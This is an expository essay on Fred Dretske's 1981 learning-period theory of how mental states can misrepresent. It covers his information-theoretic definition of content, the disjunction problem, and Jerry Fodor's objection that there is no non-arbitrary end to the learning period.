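# Dretske's learning-period account of misrepresentation and why it failed

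## Why information cannot be false and beliefs can

The philosopher Fred Dretske's learning-period account, published in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, is a theory of how a mental state can be mistaken about the world. On this account, the information that a kind of mental state carries while its owner is learning determines what the state means from then on, and later uses that do not fit that information are mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1984 that the account fails, and Dretske later replaced it with a different theory. Their dispute belongs to the theory of mental content, which asks how a thought can be about anything.

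### Content and the naturalistic constraint

The content of a mental state is how the state represents the world as being. The belief that there is milk in the fridge has the content that there is milk in the fridge, even if the fridge is empty. If it is empty, the belief misrepresents, which means it represents something as so when it is not.

Suppose a learner, perhaps a young child, has a type of brain state, R, that mice set off. R can occur many times, and each occurrence is a token of the type, just as each "the" in a novel is a token of the same word. A token gets its content from its type, so if R means "mouse", a token of R that occurs on a dark evening with no mouse in the house still means "mouse".

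What could give R that content? Many things have content only because people agreed to give it to them. By convention, "%" means percent and a red octagon means stop. Thoughts cannot in general get their content this way, because people could think about percentages and road junctions before they had these conventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out.

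Dretske and Fodor both wanted a naturalistic account of content, one that explains where content comes from without using any notion of meaning, belief or intention. Fodor's motive was his view that physicists may one day complete their list of the ultimate properties of things, and that charge will probably be on it but aboutness will not. "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else," he wrote in 1987, in a passage that Cohen quotes in *Information and Content*. Cohen turns the aim of a naturalistic account into a rule for judging theories, which is that an analysis of content may not use truth, belief or any related notion. The rule forbids saying that R means "mouse" because the learner uses R to think about mice. It also forbids saying that shrews do not count because they set R off only by mistake, since a mistake is what the theory has to explain.

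### Natural meaning

Some meaning seems to have existed before there were any thoughts. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree was twelve years old when it died, and smoke in a forest means fire. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) called this natural meaning and noticed that it cannot be false. It would be contradictory to say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles." If the patient did not have measles, the spots never meant measles, whatever the doctor thought.

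Grice contrasted this with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. The rings keep that meaning even if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is not full. Grice called this kind of meaning nonnatural. Beliefs are similar, since a false belief still has a definite content. But Grice explained nonnatural meaning by the intentions of speakers, and an intention is itself a mental state with content, so a naturalist cannot use his explanation. The naturalist has to start from something like tree rings and explain how it can give rise to something that can be wrong.

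### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske took his tools from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon's theory measures how much information passes along a channel and ignores what the information is about. If eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job, and each has the same chance, the outcome generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, whoever loses. Such quantities depend, however, on how probable an event at the source is, given a particular signal at the receiving end, and Dretske saw that these probabilities could also settle what a single signal carries. In Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the definition has two parts. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

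- Pr(s is F, given r and k) = 1, and
- Pr(s is F, given k alone) < 1.

Here s is the thing at the source, F is some property of it, and k is what the receiver already knows. The first condition requires that the signal leave no chance that s is not F. The second requires that k alone did not already settle that s is F. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, illustrates the role of k with the former vice president Dick Cheney. A person who knows that Cheney is from either Texas or Wyoming, and then learns that he is not from Texas, gets the information that he is from Wyoming. A person without that prior knowledge gets only the information that he is not from Texas.

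Dretske's own example is a fuel gauge. A driver knows only that the car was last at a petrol station some days ago, and on this knowledge alone the probability that there is fuel in the tank is 0.8. The needle points to a quarter. If the gauge works so that the needle never points there when the tank is empty, the probability of fuel given the reading is 1, and the reading carries the information that there is fuel. But if the needle sometimes sticks, and the tank is empty one time in fifty when it points to a quarter, the probability is 0.98. The reading then does not carry that information, even on the occasions when the tank does have fuel.

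The connection must also be lawful. Suppose two adjacent rooms are both at 72°F. A thermometer in one room carries information about that room's temperature but not about the other's, because its reading would be different if its own room were colder, while the temperature next door could change without affecting it. When a state's occurrence lawfully guarantees that some condition holds, the state indicates that condition or, equivalently, carries information about it.

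A signal can fail to carry one piece of information and still carry a weaker one. Dretske's later essay *Epistemology and Information* returns to the eight employees and supposes that they want to spare a colleague named Barbara, whose health is delicate. They agree to write "Herman" on the memo to their employer if the lot falls on either Herman or Barbara. Given a memo with "Herman" on it, the probability that Herman was chosen is now one half, so the memo does not carry the information that he was. But it is certain that either Herman or Barbara was chosen, so by the definition the memo carries that information. R will turn out to be in the same position as this memo.

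### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring certainty. One is that a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction, which he found unacceptable. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a signal gave a probability of 0.91 that s is F and 0.91 that s is G. The signal would carry both pieces of information. But if the two are independent, the probability that s is both F and G is about 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that s is F and G.

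His second reason concerns chains of signals. Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He called this the xerox principle because a copy of a copy preserves the information in the original. If the probability at each link is 0.91, the probability of A given C can again drop to about 0.83, which is below the threshold. C would then fail to carry the information that A, even though each link met the threshold. The third reason is that no threshold below 1 keeps information tied to knowledge. If someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody yet knows that the ball is red, and Dretske saw no reason to suppose that anyone has the information that it is.

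In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, the philosopher Patrick Suppes replies that people are used to being less sure of a conjunction than of its parts, and that information does decay as it passes from one source to another. Working scientists expect false alarms and misses from a particle counter, and they report standard errors with their measurements. Suppes thought it would be absurd to say that their experiments convey no information. He seems right about how people use the word, but his objection weakens Dretske's bag-of-balls argument less, because Dretske wanted a notion of information that could explain knowledge, and a good chance of being right is not enough for knowledge.

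Dretske answered the worry that nothing in the real world has a probability of 1 by appealing to channel conditions, the background conditions that we treat as fixed when working out what information a signal carries. The spring in a measuring instrument could weaken, and the resistance of its leads could change. If every such possibility counted, no instrument would carry information. In practice, we treat the spring's soundness as fixed and ask how the pointer varies with the quantity it measures. Channel conditions must actually hold, but nobody needs to have checked them. If an instrument has new batteries and they are working, the small chance that new batteries are defective does not stop its readings from carrying information. Dretske admitted "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to count as a channel condition.

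### From information to error

The definition gives the naturalist a good deal. It mentions probabilities and laws, and apart from k, which Dretske thought he could eliminate by applying the definition repeatedly, it mentions no minds. But it also has the feature that Grice found in the measles spots. If the probability of s's being F is 1, then s is F. Dretske accepted this without regret and compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. For a theory of knowledge the feature is welcome. For a theory of belief it leads to a contradiction in a few steps:

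1. A state carries the information that s is F only if s is F.
2. Suppose that the content of a belief is some information that the belief carries.
3. Then whatever a person believes is true.
4. But people believe falsehoods all the time.

The second step must be rejected, at least in that simple form. Refining the choice of information does not help. A signal usually carries many pieces of information at once (anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle), so Dretske's 1981 theory picks out one privileged piece as the content. But the privileged piece is still information, as Cummins (1989) observes in *Covariance II*, and so it is still true.

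### The disjunction problem

The same problem arises when we look at what causes a state. Mice cause R, but in poor light shrews sometimes cause it too, because they look much like mice. We would naturally say that R means "mouse" and that a learner who goes into R on seeing a shrew has made a mistake.

Suppose that out of every hundred tokens of R, mice set off ninety-five and shrews five. The probability that a mouse is present, given R, is 0.95, so R does not carry the information that there is a mouse. The probability that a mouse or a shrew is present, given R, is 1, so by Dretske's definition R carries the information "mouse or shrew", just as the memo carried "Herman or Barbara". If R's content is the information it carries, its content is "mouse or shrew", and the tokens that shrews set off are true, not mistaken. Cummins describes the general pattern, in which any case of misrepresentation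 is "upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content". The disjunction problem is to explain why R means "mouse" and not "mouse or shrew". The Stanford Encyclopedia traces its best-known form to Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style".

Cummins gives two reasons why shrews matter even if they rarely set R off. First, one can always describe the circumstances more fully, down to the light and the angle, until shrews in just those circumstances set R off reliably. There is then as much reason to say that R represents shrews as that it represents mice. Second, some errors are common. A person may mistake every shrew for a mouse for a whole lifetime, and a theory of content should allow for that person being wrong every time.

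Lowering the threshold, as Suppes does, would not help either. At 0.9, R would carry the information "mouse", and five tokens in a hundred would carry it falsely. But R would also carry the information "mouse or shrew", since a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer the narrower content. If the learner lived among more shrews, and shrews caused one in five tokens of R, the probability of a mouse given R would fall below the threshold. R would then no longer carry the information "mouse", and the learner could no longer be mistaken in this way.

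Some learners may really have a concept that covers both mice and shrews, and for them "mouse or shrew" is the correct content. But every error, in any state, can be redescribed this way. A fox at a distance can set off the state that is supposed to mean "dog", and so can a dose of LSD. If each new cause is added to the disjunction, no state ever misrepresents anything, and we can no longer distinguish a person who confuses two animals from one who never meant to separate them.

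Some philosophers think the disjunction problem covers more than error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* warn against equating it with the problem of how false belief is possible. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of a dog when no dog is present. That person has made no mistake, but a theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about dogs or questions. *Robustness without asymmetry* argues that there is a cluster of related problems here, which may not have a single solution. The shrew case does involve error, and there is still no agreed solution to it. Fodor later proposed that the link between shrews and R depends on the link between mice and R.

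Channel conditions let us set some possibilities aside, but they do not explain how R can be false. Suppose the absence of shrews is a channel condition. In a house with no shrews, R then carries the information that there is a mouse. If a shrew gets in, the condition no longer holds, and the token of R that the shrew causes carries no information about mice, true or false. To count that token as an error, a theory needs a further fact that gives R the content "mouse" even when R does not carry that information. The theory must be able to state this fact without mentioning meaning or mistakes. Dretske looked for it in the learner's past, in the period when R was first forming.

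## Dretske's 1981 proposal: content is fixed during learning

Dretske answered that a state can keep, as its content, information that it no longer carries. While the learner is finding out what mice are, R carries the information that there is a mouse. That information becomes the content of R as a type. Every later token of R has the same content, so a learner who goes into R on seeing a shrew falsely believes that there is a mouse.

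### From maps to children

Dretske explained the idea with a map. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, whether or not there is any. The ink has this meaning because mapmakers have given it the role of carrying that information. As long as they work faithfully, blue ink appears only where there is water, and a reader can learn about the water from the ink. But an ignorant or careless mapmaker may colour in a lake that dried up years ago. That patch carries no information about water, but it still means water because it belongs to a type of mark whose role is to carry that information, and so the map is wrong.

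Mapmakers chose blue for water by convention. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a doctoral dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, similarly notes that the double red lines that stand for a highway could just as well have been double green or dotted black. Nobody assigns roles to brain states this way. If R has a role, it must have acquired it by some natural process, and Dretske proposed that the process is learning.

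Dretske's example is a child learning what a bird is. An adult shows her birds and things that are not birds, and lets her know when she gets them right. If the teaching works, she ends up with an internal state that responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. Dretske did not try to explain how the brain manages this, and wrote that as far as he was concerned it was "a miracle". He claimed only that the child now has a new type of state, which developed to encode that information.

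The child then sees an airplane and says "bird". This is a mistaken belief only if she has represented the airplane as a bird. On Dretske's theory she has, because the airplane set off a token of the type she developed to encode the information that something is a bird. Slater describes the type as a concept and the token as a belief. The concept has a gap, like the "x" in "x is a bird", and the object that sets off the token fills it. The child therefore mistakenly believes of the airplane that it is a bird.

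### During learning and afterwards

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, quotes what he takes to be the crucial passage of Dretske's book. Dretske writes that in the learning situation, people take special care that the signals reaching the learner are strong enough to deliver the required information. For example, a teacher shows a child birds that are close by and in good light. If the teacher pointed at distant specks that might be birds or kites, the signals would leave some chance that the specks were not birds, so the child's state would form without the information that they were. Once the state has formed, nobody needs to take this care. Signals that lack the information can then trigger tokens of the state, and those tokens may be false.

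In the running example, suppose that a teacher shows the learner mice in good light, together with kittens, slippers and balls of wool, until R occurs when, and only when, a mouse is in plain view. The probability of a mouse, given R, is then 1, so by the definition of information R carries the information that there is a mouse. After the learning period ends, shrews begin to set off five tokens in every hundred. R then stops carrying this information, even in the ninety-five tokens that mice set off. But on Dretske's account all hundred tokens still have the content that there is a mouse, so ninety-five are true and five are false.

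It follows, as Dretske accepted, that a belief can be true without carrying the information that would guarantee its truth. A gullible man who believes almost anything people tell him might come to believe that there are three elephants in the backyard, whether or not there are any. Even if he is right, his belief carries no information about elephants, because his beliefs on such subjects have no reliable connection with the facts. But if he looks out of the window and sees the elephants, the information that they are there causes him to believe it, and he then knows it. Dretske therefore used information both to explain how a state gets its meaning during learning and to distinguish knowledge from mere true belief when someone is in that state later.

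### How a state can respond to information

Dretske held that information can be said to cause a belief when the feature of a signal that carries the information also causes the belief. This was his reply to the doubt that information, unlike a sound or a pattern of light, may seem too abstract to cause anything. In his example, a host and a friend have agreed on a signal of three quick knocks, a pause, and three more quick knocks. The host hears the signal and concludes that the friend has arrived. The pattern of the knocks carries the information that it is the friend, and the pattern also causes the host's belief. The same knocks may frighten away a fly, but the information did not cause the fly to leave, because any knocks as loud would have had the same effect.

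So R responds to the information that there is a mouse if the features of the signal that set R off are the ones that carry this information. These features can vary, because a sleeping mouse and a running mouse send very different patterns of light to the eye. Dretske thought that the inputs that lead to a single belief may share no physical property apart from their relations to other things. In that case, we can describe what sets the state off only by mentioning the information.

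Slater thinks that Dretske needs more than this. Dretske describes a learner as selecting one piece of information and discarding the rest, and discarding information is different from merely losing it. If a bookbinder trims a manuscript and cuts off the last line because of its position on the page, the manuscript loses the information in that line, but nobody has discarded it. Slater finds no argument in the book that a learner must be sensitive to content in the way that discarding requires. The example of the knocks gives Dretske part of a reply. Feedback strengthens the child's response to certain features of what she sees because those features go with birds, whereas the meaning of the last line played no part in the binder's cut. This explains how learning can favour one piece of information without supposing that the child already understands it, but it does not yet explain which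 piece learning favours.

### Choosing one piece of information

Dretske called one piece of information nested in another when anything that carries the second always carries the first too. "Rectangle" is nested in "square" by logic, and "contains oxygen" is nested in "water" by natural law. So when R carries the information that there is a mouse, it also carries the information that there is an animal, and that there is a mouse or a shrew. Saying that R means whatever it carried during learning therefore doesn't settle what R means, unless the theory also provides a way to choose among these.

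In *Sensation and Perception*, an extract from the book, Dretske (1981) gave "digital" and "analog" a special sense. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no information about s except what is nested in s's being F. It carries that information in analog form if it also carries more specific information about s.

Suppose there is coffee in a cup. If someone says "The cup has coffee in it", the utterance carries this information in digital form, because it gives no further detail about the cup. A photograph carries the same information in analog form, because it cannot show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much there is and what shape the cup is. Similarly, a drawing that shows that two objects differ in size must also show which is larger, whereas a sentence can leave that out.

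Dretske compared sensory experience to a photograph and belief to a sentence. A person who glances round a well-lit room may see all twenty-eight people in it. Her experience contains the information that there are twenty-eight people, but she has not counted them and does not believe that there are twenty-eight. To form a belief, she has to extract one piece of information from the experience and leave out the rest.

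Dretske illustrated this step with a device to help new drivers change gear. A speedometer registers any of a hundred speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, and passes its reading to a converter that can sound four tones. The lowest tone sounds from 0 to 14 mph, the next from 15 to 24, the third from 25 to 49 and the highest from 50 to 99. If all hundred speeds are equally likely, a reading of 43 mph carries log₂ 100 bits of information, or about 6.6. The third tone narrows the hundred speeds only to twenty-five, so it carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The converter loses more than two thirds of the information, but it treats 43 mph and 32 mph as the same. Dretske held that a system cannot classify or recognise anything until it loses information in this way. A computer program that matched each letter A against a template of exactly the right size and typeface would lose no information, so it would not be recognising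 the letter.

This device cannot learn. Its speedometer already registers whether the car is going between 30 and 35 mph, but the converter cannot change so that it sounds a tone for just those speeds. A child can change in this way. With her good eyesight, she may already get more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does, and still not know that it is a daffodil. Looking at it through a magnifying glass would not help, because she has to learn to recode the information she already gets, so that one state occurs in response to daffodils whatever their size or position.

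Dretske used a slightly stricter test, quoted by Slater, for the content of a state. A state has the content that s is F if it carries the information that s is F and carries no other information, about s or anything else, in which that information is nested. The test excludes "animal" and "mouse or shrew" as contents of R because both are nested in "mouse", which R also carried during learning. It excludes contents that are too specific because the state does not carry that information. For example, a child sees birds of many colours, flying and perching, and a single state comes to respond to them all. That state carries no information about colour or posture, so it cannot mean "brown perching bird".

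### Water, rust and air

A teacher's examples may leave it open which piece of information the child has learned to respond to. Dretske considered a child who learns what water is. By natural law, every sample of water that the teacher shows her contains oxygen atoms. So every signal that she learns to call "water" carries both the information that the sample is water and the information that it contains oxygen atoms. Why should we say that she has learned the concept of water rather than the concept of things containing oxygen atoms?

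Dretske replied that we can test her with things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust and air. If she does not call them water, she is not responding to the features of the signals that carry the information about oxygen. This fits the rule about digital form. If rust and air did set off her state, the probability of water, given the state, would be less than 1, so the state would not carry the information that something is water. The most specific information it carried might well be that the thing contains oxygen. Because rust and air do not set it off, the state can carry the information that something is water, with the information about oxygen only nested in that information.

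The test covers more than the samples the child learned from. Dretske appealed to how she would respond to rust, which she may never have seen during her training. He also conceded that training may leave her with only an approximation to the concept of water, which she may later refine until it is more like an adult's.

No test of this kind can separate water from H₂O. All water is H₂O and all H₂O is water, so neither piece of information is more specific than the other. According to Slater, Dretske separated them by looking at the parts of the state. A state with the content that something is H₂O has concepts of hydrogen and oxygen as parts, and the child's state does not. Dretske counted two concepts as one if neither has parts and they apply, by natural law, to exactly the same things. This seems reasonable, since nothing about the information a learner receives could separate them.

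### The account in six conditions

A state also has to affect behaviour before it counts as a belief. The experience of watching a truck go by has a content in Dretske's sense, though only a very long sentence could express it. Dretske did not call it a belief, because this content does not control what the person does. The child's state does control something, since it leads her to say "bird". Yet he did not think that behaviour determines what a belief is about. In his view only the origin of the state does that. The whole account, for a learner, a state type R and a property F, comes to this:

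1. During the learning period, the learner meets things that are F and things that are not, gets feedback on her responses, and receives signals good enough to carry the information that a thing is F.
2. By the end of the period, R responds to the information that a thing is F. The features of the signals that set R off are the features that carry this information, and R carries it too.
3. R carries no other information in which the information that the thing is F is nested.
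4. R controls some of the learner's behaviour because it carries this information.
5. The information that the thing is F becomes the content of the type R, and nothing that sets R off after the learning period changes this.
6. Each later token of R represents whatever set it off as being F, even if the token does not carry the information that it is F.

A later token misrepresents if the thing that set it off is not F.

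Condition 1 describes a pupil with a teacher, though Dretske left room for innate concepts. Slater noticed that condition 5 is ambiguous. Dretske sometimes wrote of the information that was instrumental in forming the state, which is a matter of cause and effect, and sometimes of the information that the state was developed to carry, which suggests a purpose. These claims differ because a process can have a cause without having a goal. Slater thinks Dretske had purposes in mind from the start, and his later writings support her, since in them he described the 1981 view in terms of the function that a state acquires. Fodor read the account causally, so that the correlations set up during learning determine the content. The causal reading is also safer for a naturalist, who would otherwise have to explain where the purpose came from.

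### How the account handles error

One premise of the argument that all beliefs are true was that a belief's content is information the belief itself carries. Under conditions 5 and 6, the content of the child's belief about the airplane is instead the information that earlier tokens of the same type carried when she was looking at birds. Those earlier tokens had to be true, but it doesn't follow that her belief about the airplane is true.

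Gökel (2018), in *The Trouble of Misrepresentation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account*, objects that the theory has already ruled out misrepresentation, because a state that carries the information that s is F cannot occur unless s is F. He argues that explaining how errors arise after training cannot make misrepresentation possible again. His objection depends on a mistaken token having to carry the information that gives it its content, but on Dretske's account the token only has to belong to a type that acquired its content from that information.

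The account also explains error without an interpreter. Slater describes a watch that stopped at 1:37. At 2:48 it gives the wrong time to someone trying to get to class on time, but a detective could treat the same hands as a correct sign of when the watch stopped. Whether the watch is wrong depends on what somebody wants to use it for. The child's mistake about the airplane is supposed to depend only on how her own state was formed, not on whether anyone else takes it as a sign of something. Her teacher helped form that state, though, and Fodor would ask whether the account can describe the teacher's part without mentioning what the teacher intended.

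On Dretske's account, content depends on history, so two people who now respond in the same way can have states with different contents. Suppose Anna learned from mice alone, while Ben's teacher rewarded him for responding to both mice and shrews. Today, both animals trigger the same type of internal state in each of them. Anna's state means "mouse", so she is mistaken when a shrew triggers it, whereas Ben's means "mouse or shrew", so he is right about both animals. On a theory based only on what causes the state today, Anna's and Ben's states would have the same content.

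Anna's errors can also be very common. If she moves to a house where shrews cause nine out of every ten tokens, her state still means "mouse", so all of those tokens are errors.

The University of Houston's *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* describe the later shrews as poaching on a connection that mice have already set up. On Dretske's account, mice have priority simply because they came first, so he did not need the dependence between the two links that Fodor later proposed. But this makes content depend heavily on timing. If a shrew sets off R during the learning period, and nobody corrects the learner, it may help give R the content "mouse or shrew". If the same shrew sets off R a week later, after the period has ended, the learner has made a mistake.

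## Fodor's first objection: when does the learning period end?

If the timing of a single shrew can affect what R means, it matters when the learning period ends. Fodor called the appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". His first reason was that there is no moment when teaching stops "merely" shaping how a learner uses a symbol and she starts using it "in earnest". He published this objection in 1984 and returned to Dretske's proposal in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*.

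### The argument

Fodor gives the objection only two sentences. A fuller version runs like this:

1. On Dretske's account, the content that R has when the learning period ends settles which later tokens are true and which are false.
2. Different end points can give R different contents, so that the same later token is true on one choice and false on another.
3. If that token really is false, some fact must make one end point the right one, and a naturalist must be able to state this fact without mentioning meaning, belief, intention or error.
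4. No fact of this kind picks out an end point, because the processes that shape R during lessons go on shaping it afterwards.
5. So the account does not settle whether the token is false.

Dretske needs a more precise end to the learning period than anyone needs for childhood, because he is trying to explain the distinction between truth and falsity. As Fodor says, the notion of a learning period has to be rigorous enough to support that distinction. The third step may seem too strict because plenty of other real distinctions have no sharp line, but they don't have to meet this requirement.

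### An example in thirteen weeks

Suppose a child is having lessons on mice, and in week 4 mice, shrews and voles all set off R. Out of every hundred tokens of R, mice cause sixty, shrews twenty-five and voles fifteen. Given R, the probability of a mouse is 0.6, and the probability of a mouse or a shrew is 0.85. The probability of a mouse, a shrew or a vole is 1, so the most specific information R carries is "mouse, shrew or vole".

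By week 8 voles no longer set R off, and R carries the information "mouse or shrew". By week 12 only mice set it off in good light, which is the only light her teacher uses, and R carries the information that there is a mouse. Then, one evening in week 13, a shrew runs along a dim hallway and sets R off. Whether the child has made a mistake depends on when her learning ended:

| Learning ended in | R then responded to | R means | Shrew in week 13 | Vole in week 13 |
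|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | mice, shrews and voles | "mouse, shrew or vole" | true | true |
| Week 8 | mice and shrews | "mouse or shrew" | true | false |
| Week 12 | mice only, in good light | "mouse" | false | false |

The last column covers the case where a vole triggers R in the same hallway. The child's brain and history are the same in every row, and only the date we call the end of learning changes. We cannot make her right or wrong about an animal by choosing a date, so if she is wrong about the shrew, something must make week 12 the correct choice.

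She may also still be learning in week 13. Then the shrew in the hallway is one more thing that R responds to during learning, R carries only the information "mouse or shrew", and the token is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility of "lifelong learning". If learning lasted a lifetime, no token would come after it, and on Dretske's account no token could be mistaken.

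Dretske also has to take R's content from the end of the period rather than the whole of it. Over the twelve weeks, shrews and voles set R off many times, so the most specific information R carried throughout was "mouse, shrew or vole". If those early tokens counted, a learner who started out confused could never acquire a state that meant "mouse". The account therefore relies on how R responds at or near a single moment, and needs a way to identify that moment.

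### Lessons, plateaus and settled neurons

The simplest proposal is that learning ends when the lessons do. We can date the last lesson without mentioning meaning, but the date is arbitrary because it may have little to do with the learner. Suppose two children, Clara and David, respond in the same way until week 8, when Clara's teacher falls ill and her lessons stop. Clara keeps putting out cheese and notices that the mice eat it and the shrews leave it. By week 12, in good light her R responds only to mice. David reaches the same point with his teacher's help. If content depended on the last lesson, R would mean "mouse or shrew" in Clara for the rest of her life and "mouse" in David, although both now respond to the same animals and both learned to do so from feedback.

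Insisting on the date anyway does not help, because we could identify the last day of lessons in purely physical terms and still have no idea why content should depend on it. Cummins explains the problem with this kind of move in *Covariance II*, though his target there is Fodor's own theory. He imagines someone who says that a thing's temperature depends on how much caloric is in it, caloric being the fluid that people once took heat to be. Asked what caloric is, this person describes a pan of tap water on a lighted stove and says that caloric is whatever increases in the water. We can now identify caloric, but we still can't explain what it is.

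A better proposal is that learning ends when the child's responses level off, perhaps, since they change quickly at first and more slowly later. But responses can level off more than once. Suppose the child responds in the same way throughout weeks 8 and 9 and then improves again. Learning ended in week 8 if the test requires two steady weeks, but in week 12 if it requires four and her responses in good light stay the same from then on. Nothing about the child makes one test more correct than the other. Dretske himself was wary of arbitrary cut-offs. He wrote in the *Précis* that one of his objections to setting the threshold for information below 1 was that there is no nonarbitrary place to put it.

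The learner's accuracy when she stops improving also matters. Suppose that, at that point, ninety-five of every hundred tokens of R are responses to mice and five are responses to shrews. R then carries only the information "mouse or shrew", so that is what it means, and she cannot mistake a shrew for a mouse. Dretske could avoid this result by requiring her to reach perfection before her learning counts as complete. But Cummins points out that organisms seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect. If only perfect learners count, he argues, we have no reason to think that there are any learning periods.

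Dretske has a partial answer, because he required perfection only under the good conditions a teacher provides. A child may well be able to tell mice from shrews without fail when the animal is on a table in front of her. But then the date when learning ends depends on how good the conditions have to be. Suppose that in week 8 a shrew still fools her from across the room, though not when she holds it in her hand. R already carries the information "mouse" in week 8 if we count only the animals in her hand, but not until week 12 if we also count those across the room. Dretske had admitted that the choice of channel conditions is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic, and here that choice would decide when learning ended.

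Perhaps the learning period could be dated more firmly by looking at the brain. R is a type of brain state, and the connections that produce it might stop changing at some point. Dretske's wording suggests something like this, since Slater quotes him as writing of the information that "crystallized" a structure. She also quotes his admission that he knew little about some of the relevant research, including developmental psychology, and was prepared to see parts of his analysis condemned as factually inadequate. So he might have welcomed a date from neuroscience.

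Neuroscience probably couldn't provide one. Engineers can build a machine that stops changing when its training stops, but a brain keeps changing for as long as the animal can learn. If learning ends only when all change stops, it may last for life. If it ends when the connections change slowly enough, someone has to choose the rate, and that choice is as arbitrary as the choice between two steady weeks and four. It's also unclear which connections should count. The cells that make up R might settle in week 8, while the parts of the visual system that supply them keep improving until only mice trigger R.

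### Mastering the concept

Many people would say that learning ends when the child knows what a mouse is, and descriptions of Dretske's account often assume this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, for example, the training is over once the state has acquired the function of responding to dogs.

This criterion gives the right answer in the example only because we already know which concept we want the child to master. By week 4, R responds only to mice, shrews and voles. If the concept is "mouse, shrew or vole", she has mastered it by then and gets worse at applying it afterwards. If the concept is "mouse or shrew", she masters it by week 8. To choose week 12, we have to assume that R means "mouse" or is on the way to meaning it. But the learning period was supposed to explain why R means "mouse", so the criterion is circular.

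Some theories separate the situations in which a symbol gets its meaning from those in which it can be false. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, a master's thesis on Fodor's theory of content, observes that an informational theory does not itself contain a way to separate them, so its defenders must state one independently. Mastery of a concept can't be that independent condition if mastery means having a state with the right content. A naturalist also can't explain content by appealing to which concept the teacher is trying to teach, because her aim is an intention.

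The Stanford Encyclopedia's statement of Fodor's objection has a similar difficulty, because it describes learning in terms of hypotheses, which already have content. Its learner sometimes entertains the hypothesis that a symbol means one thing, sometimes the hypothesis that it means another, and sometimes simply uses it in one of these ways, with all of these mixed together. This is a fair picture of children, who can struggle through right and wrong uses of a word for a long time before they settle on one. But even if we could separate the times when a child was trying out a meaning from the times when she was using it, a naturalist could not use that difference to explain where meaning comes from.

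Dretske made the end of learning harder to find by allowing in the *Précis* that a child's concept of water "may be refined" after her training. Suppose that both water and clear vinegar set off the child's state when her training ends, but a year later only water does.

We could say that the state first meant "water or vinegar" and later came to mean "water". In that case, either its content changed after the learning period, which the account does not allow, or the year of refinement was part of the learning period. Or we could say that the state meant "water" all along and the child got better at recognising water. She was then wrong about vinegar during that year, as most people would say. But the state would have meant "water" before it ever carried the information that something was water, which Dretske's account also rules out. He described both refinement and learning as changes in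 how the state responds to information, so he gave no reason to treat them as different processes. He also cannot use the adult's concept as the standard, because the content of that concept needs explaining too.

### Does the boundary have to be sharp?

Dretske could reply that his account doesn't need an exact date. There are boys and men even though nobody can say on which day a boy becomes a man. In the same way, the child is clearly still learning about mice in week 1 and clearly isn't thirty years later. Dretske makes a similar point about emptiness in the *Précis*. If dust and molecules counted as things, no pocket or refrigerator would ever be empty, yet the word "empty" is still useful.

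This reply works for many cases. A token counts as clearly false if it is false on every reasonable choice of end point. Suppose that for thirty years after week 12, only mice set R off in good light. If we consider only what happens in good light, R means "mouse" whether we end the learning period in week 12, at age ten or at age twenty. If a shrew sets R off on a dark evening when she is forty, her belief is clearly false. The token in week 13 may remain unclear, because some people might reasonably say that her learning ended in week 8. That would be a minor problem, since it is often hard to say what a beginner means.

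But this holds only if we leave out what happens in poor light. Over thirty years, shrews will have set R off on many dark evenings. If the learning period lasts until she is twenty and includes those evenings, the most specific information that R carried during it was "mouse or shrew", and her belief at forty is true. The later end points agree with week 12 only if we count just the tokens that occur in good conditions. In that case, the conditions determine which tokens give R its content, regardless of the date.

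Dretske could accept this, since he already required good signals during learning. He could drop the time limit and say that R means whatever it indicates in good conditions, at any age. Cummins thinks Dretske's proposal is already essentially the view that a state's content is the information it would carry in ideal conditions, plus the implausible claim that conditions during learning are ideal.

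This version avoids Fodor's question about dates but requires us to say which conditions are good. Daylight is good for recognising mice and bad for recognising stars. If we define good conditions for R as those in which only mice set it off, we already assume that R means "mouse". Cummins sees no way to distinguish the learning situation from other situations without this kind of circularity. The change would also make the learner's history matter much less, and that history allowed Dretske to say that two people who now respond in the same way can mean different things.

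### Content that settles gradually

Another reply is that R has no definite content in the early weeks and acquires it gradually. Dretske comes close to this when he writes that nothing of cognitive significance has taken place until the right kind of structure has developed. On this view, the child was neither right nor wrong about a shrew in week 4, because she did not yet have a belief that could be true or false. This seems plausible for young children, since a two-year-old who calls every small furry animal a mouse may not mean anything definite enough to include or exclude shrews.

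The reply also makes the lack of a sharp boundary less serious. In the table, moving the end of learning from week 12 to week 8 turns a false belief into a true one. If R's content is indefinite until it settles, moving the date it settles turns a false belief into one that is neither true nor false. The lack of a sharp line between those two is easier to accept.

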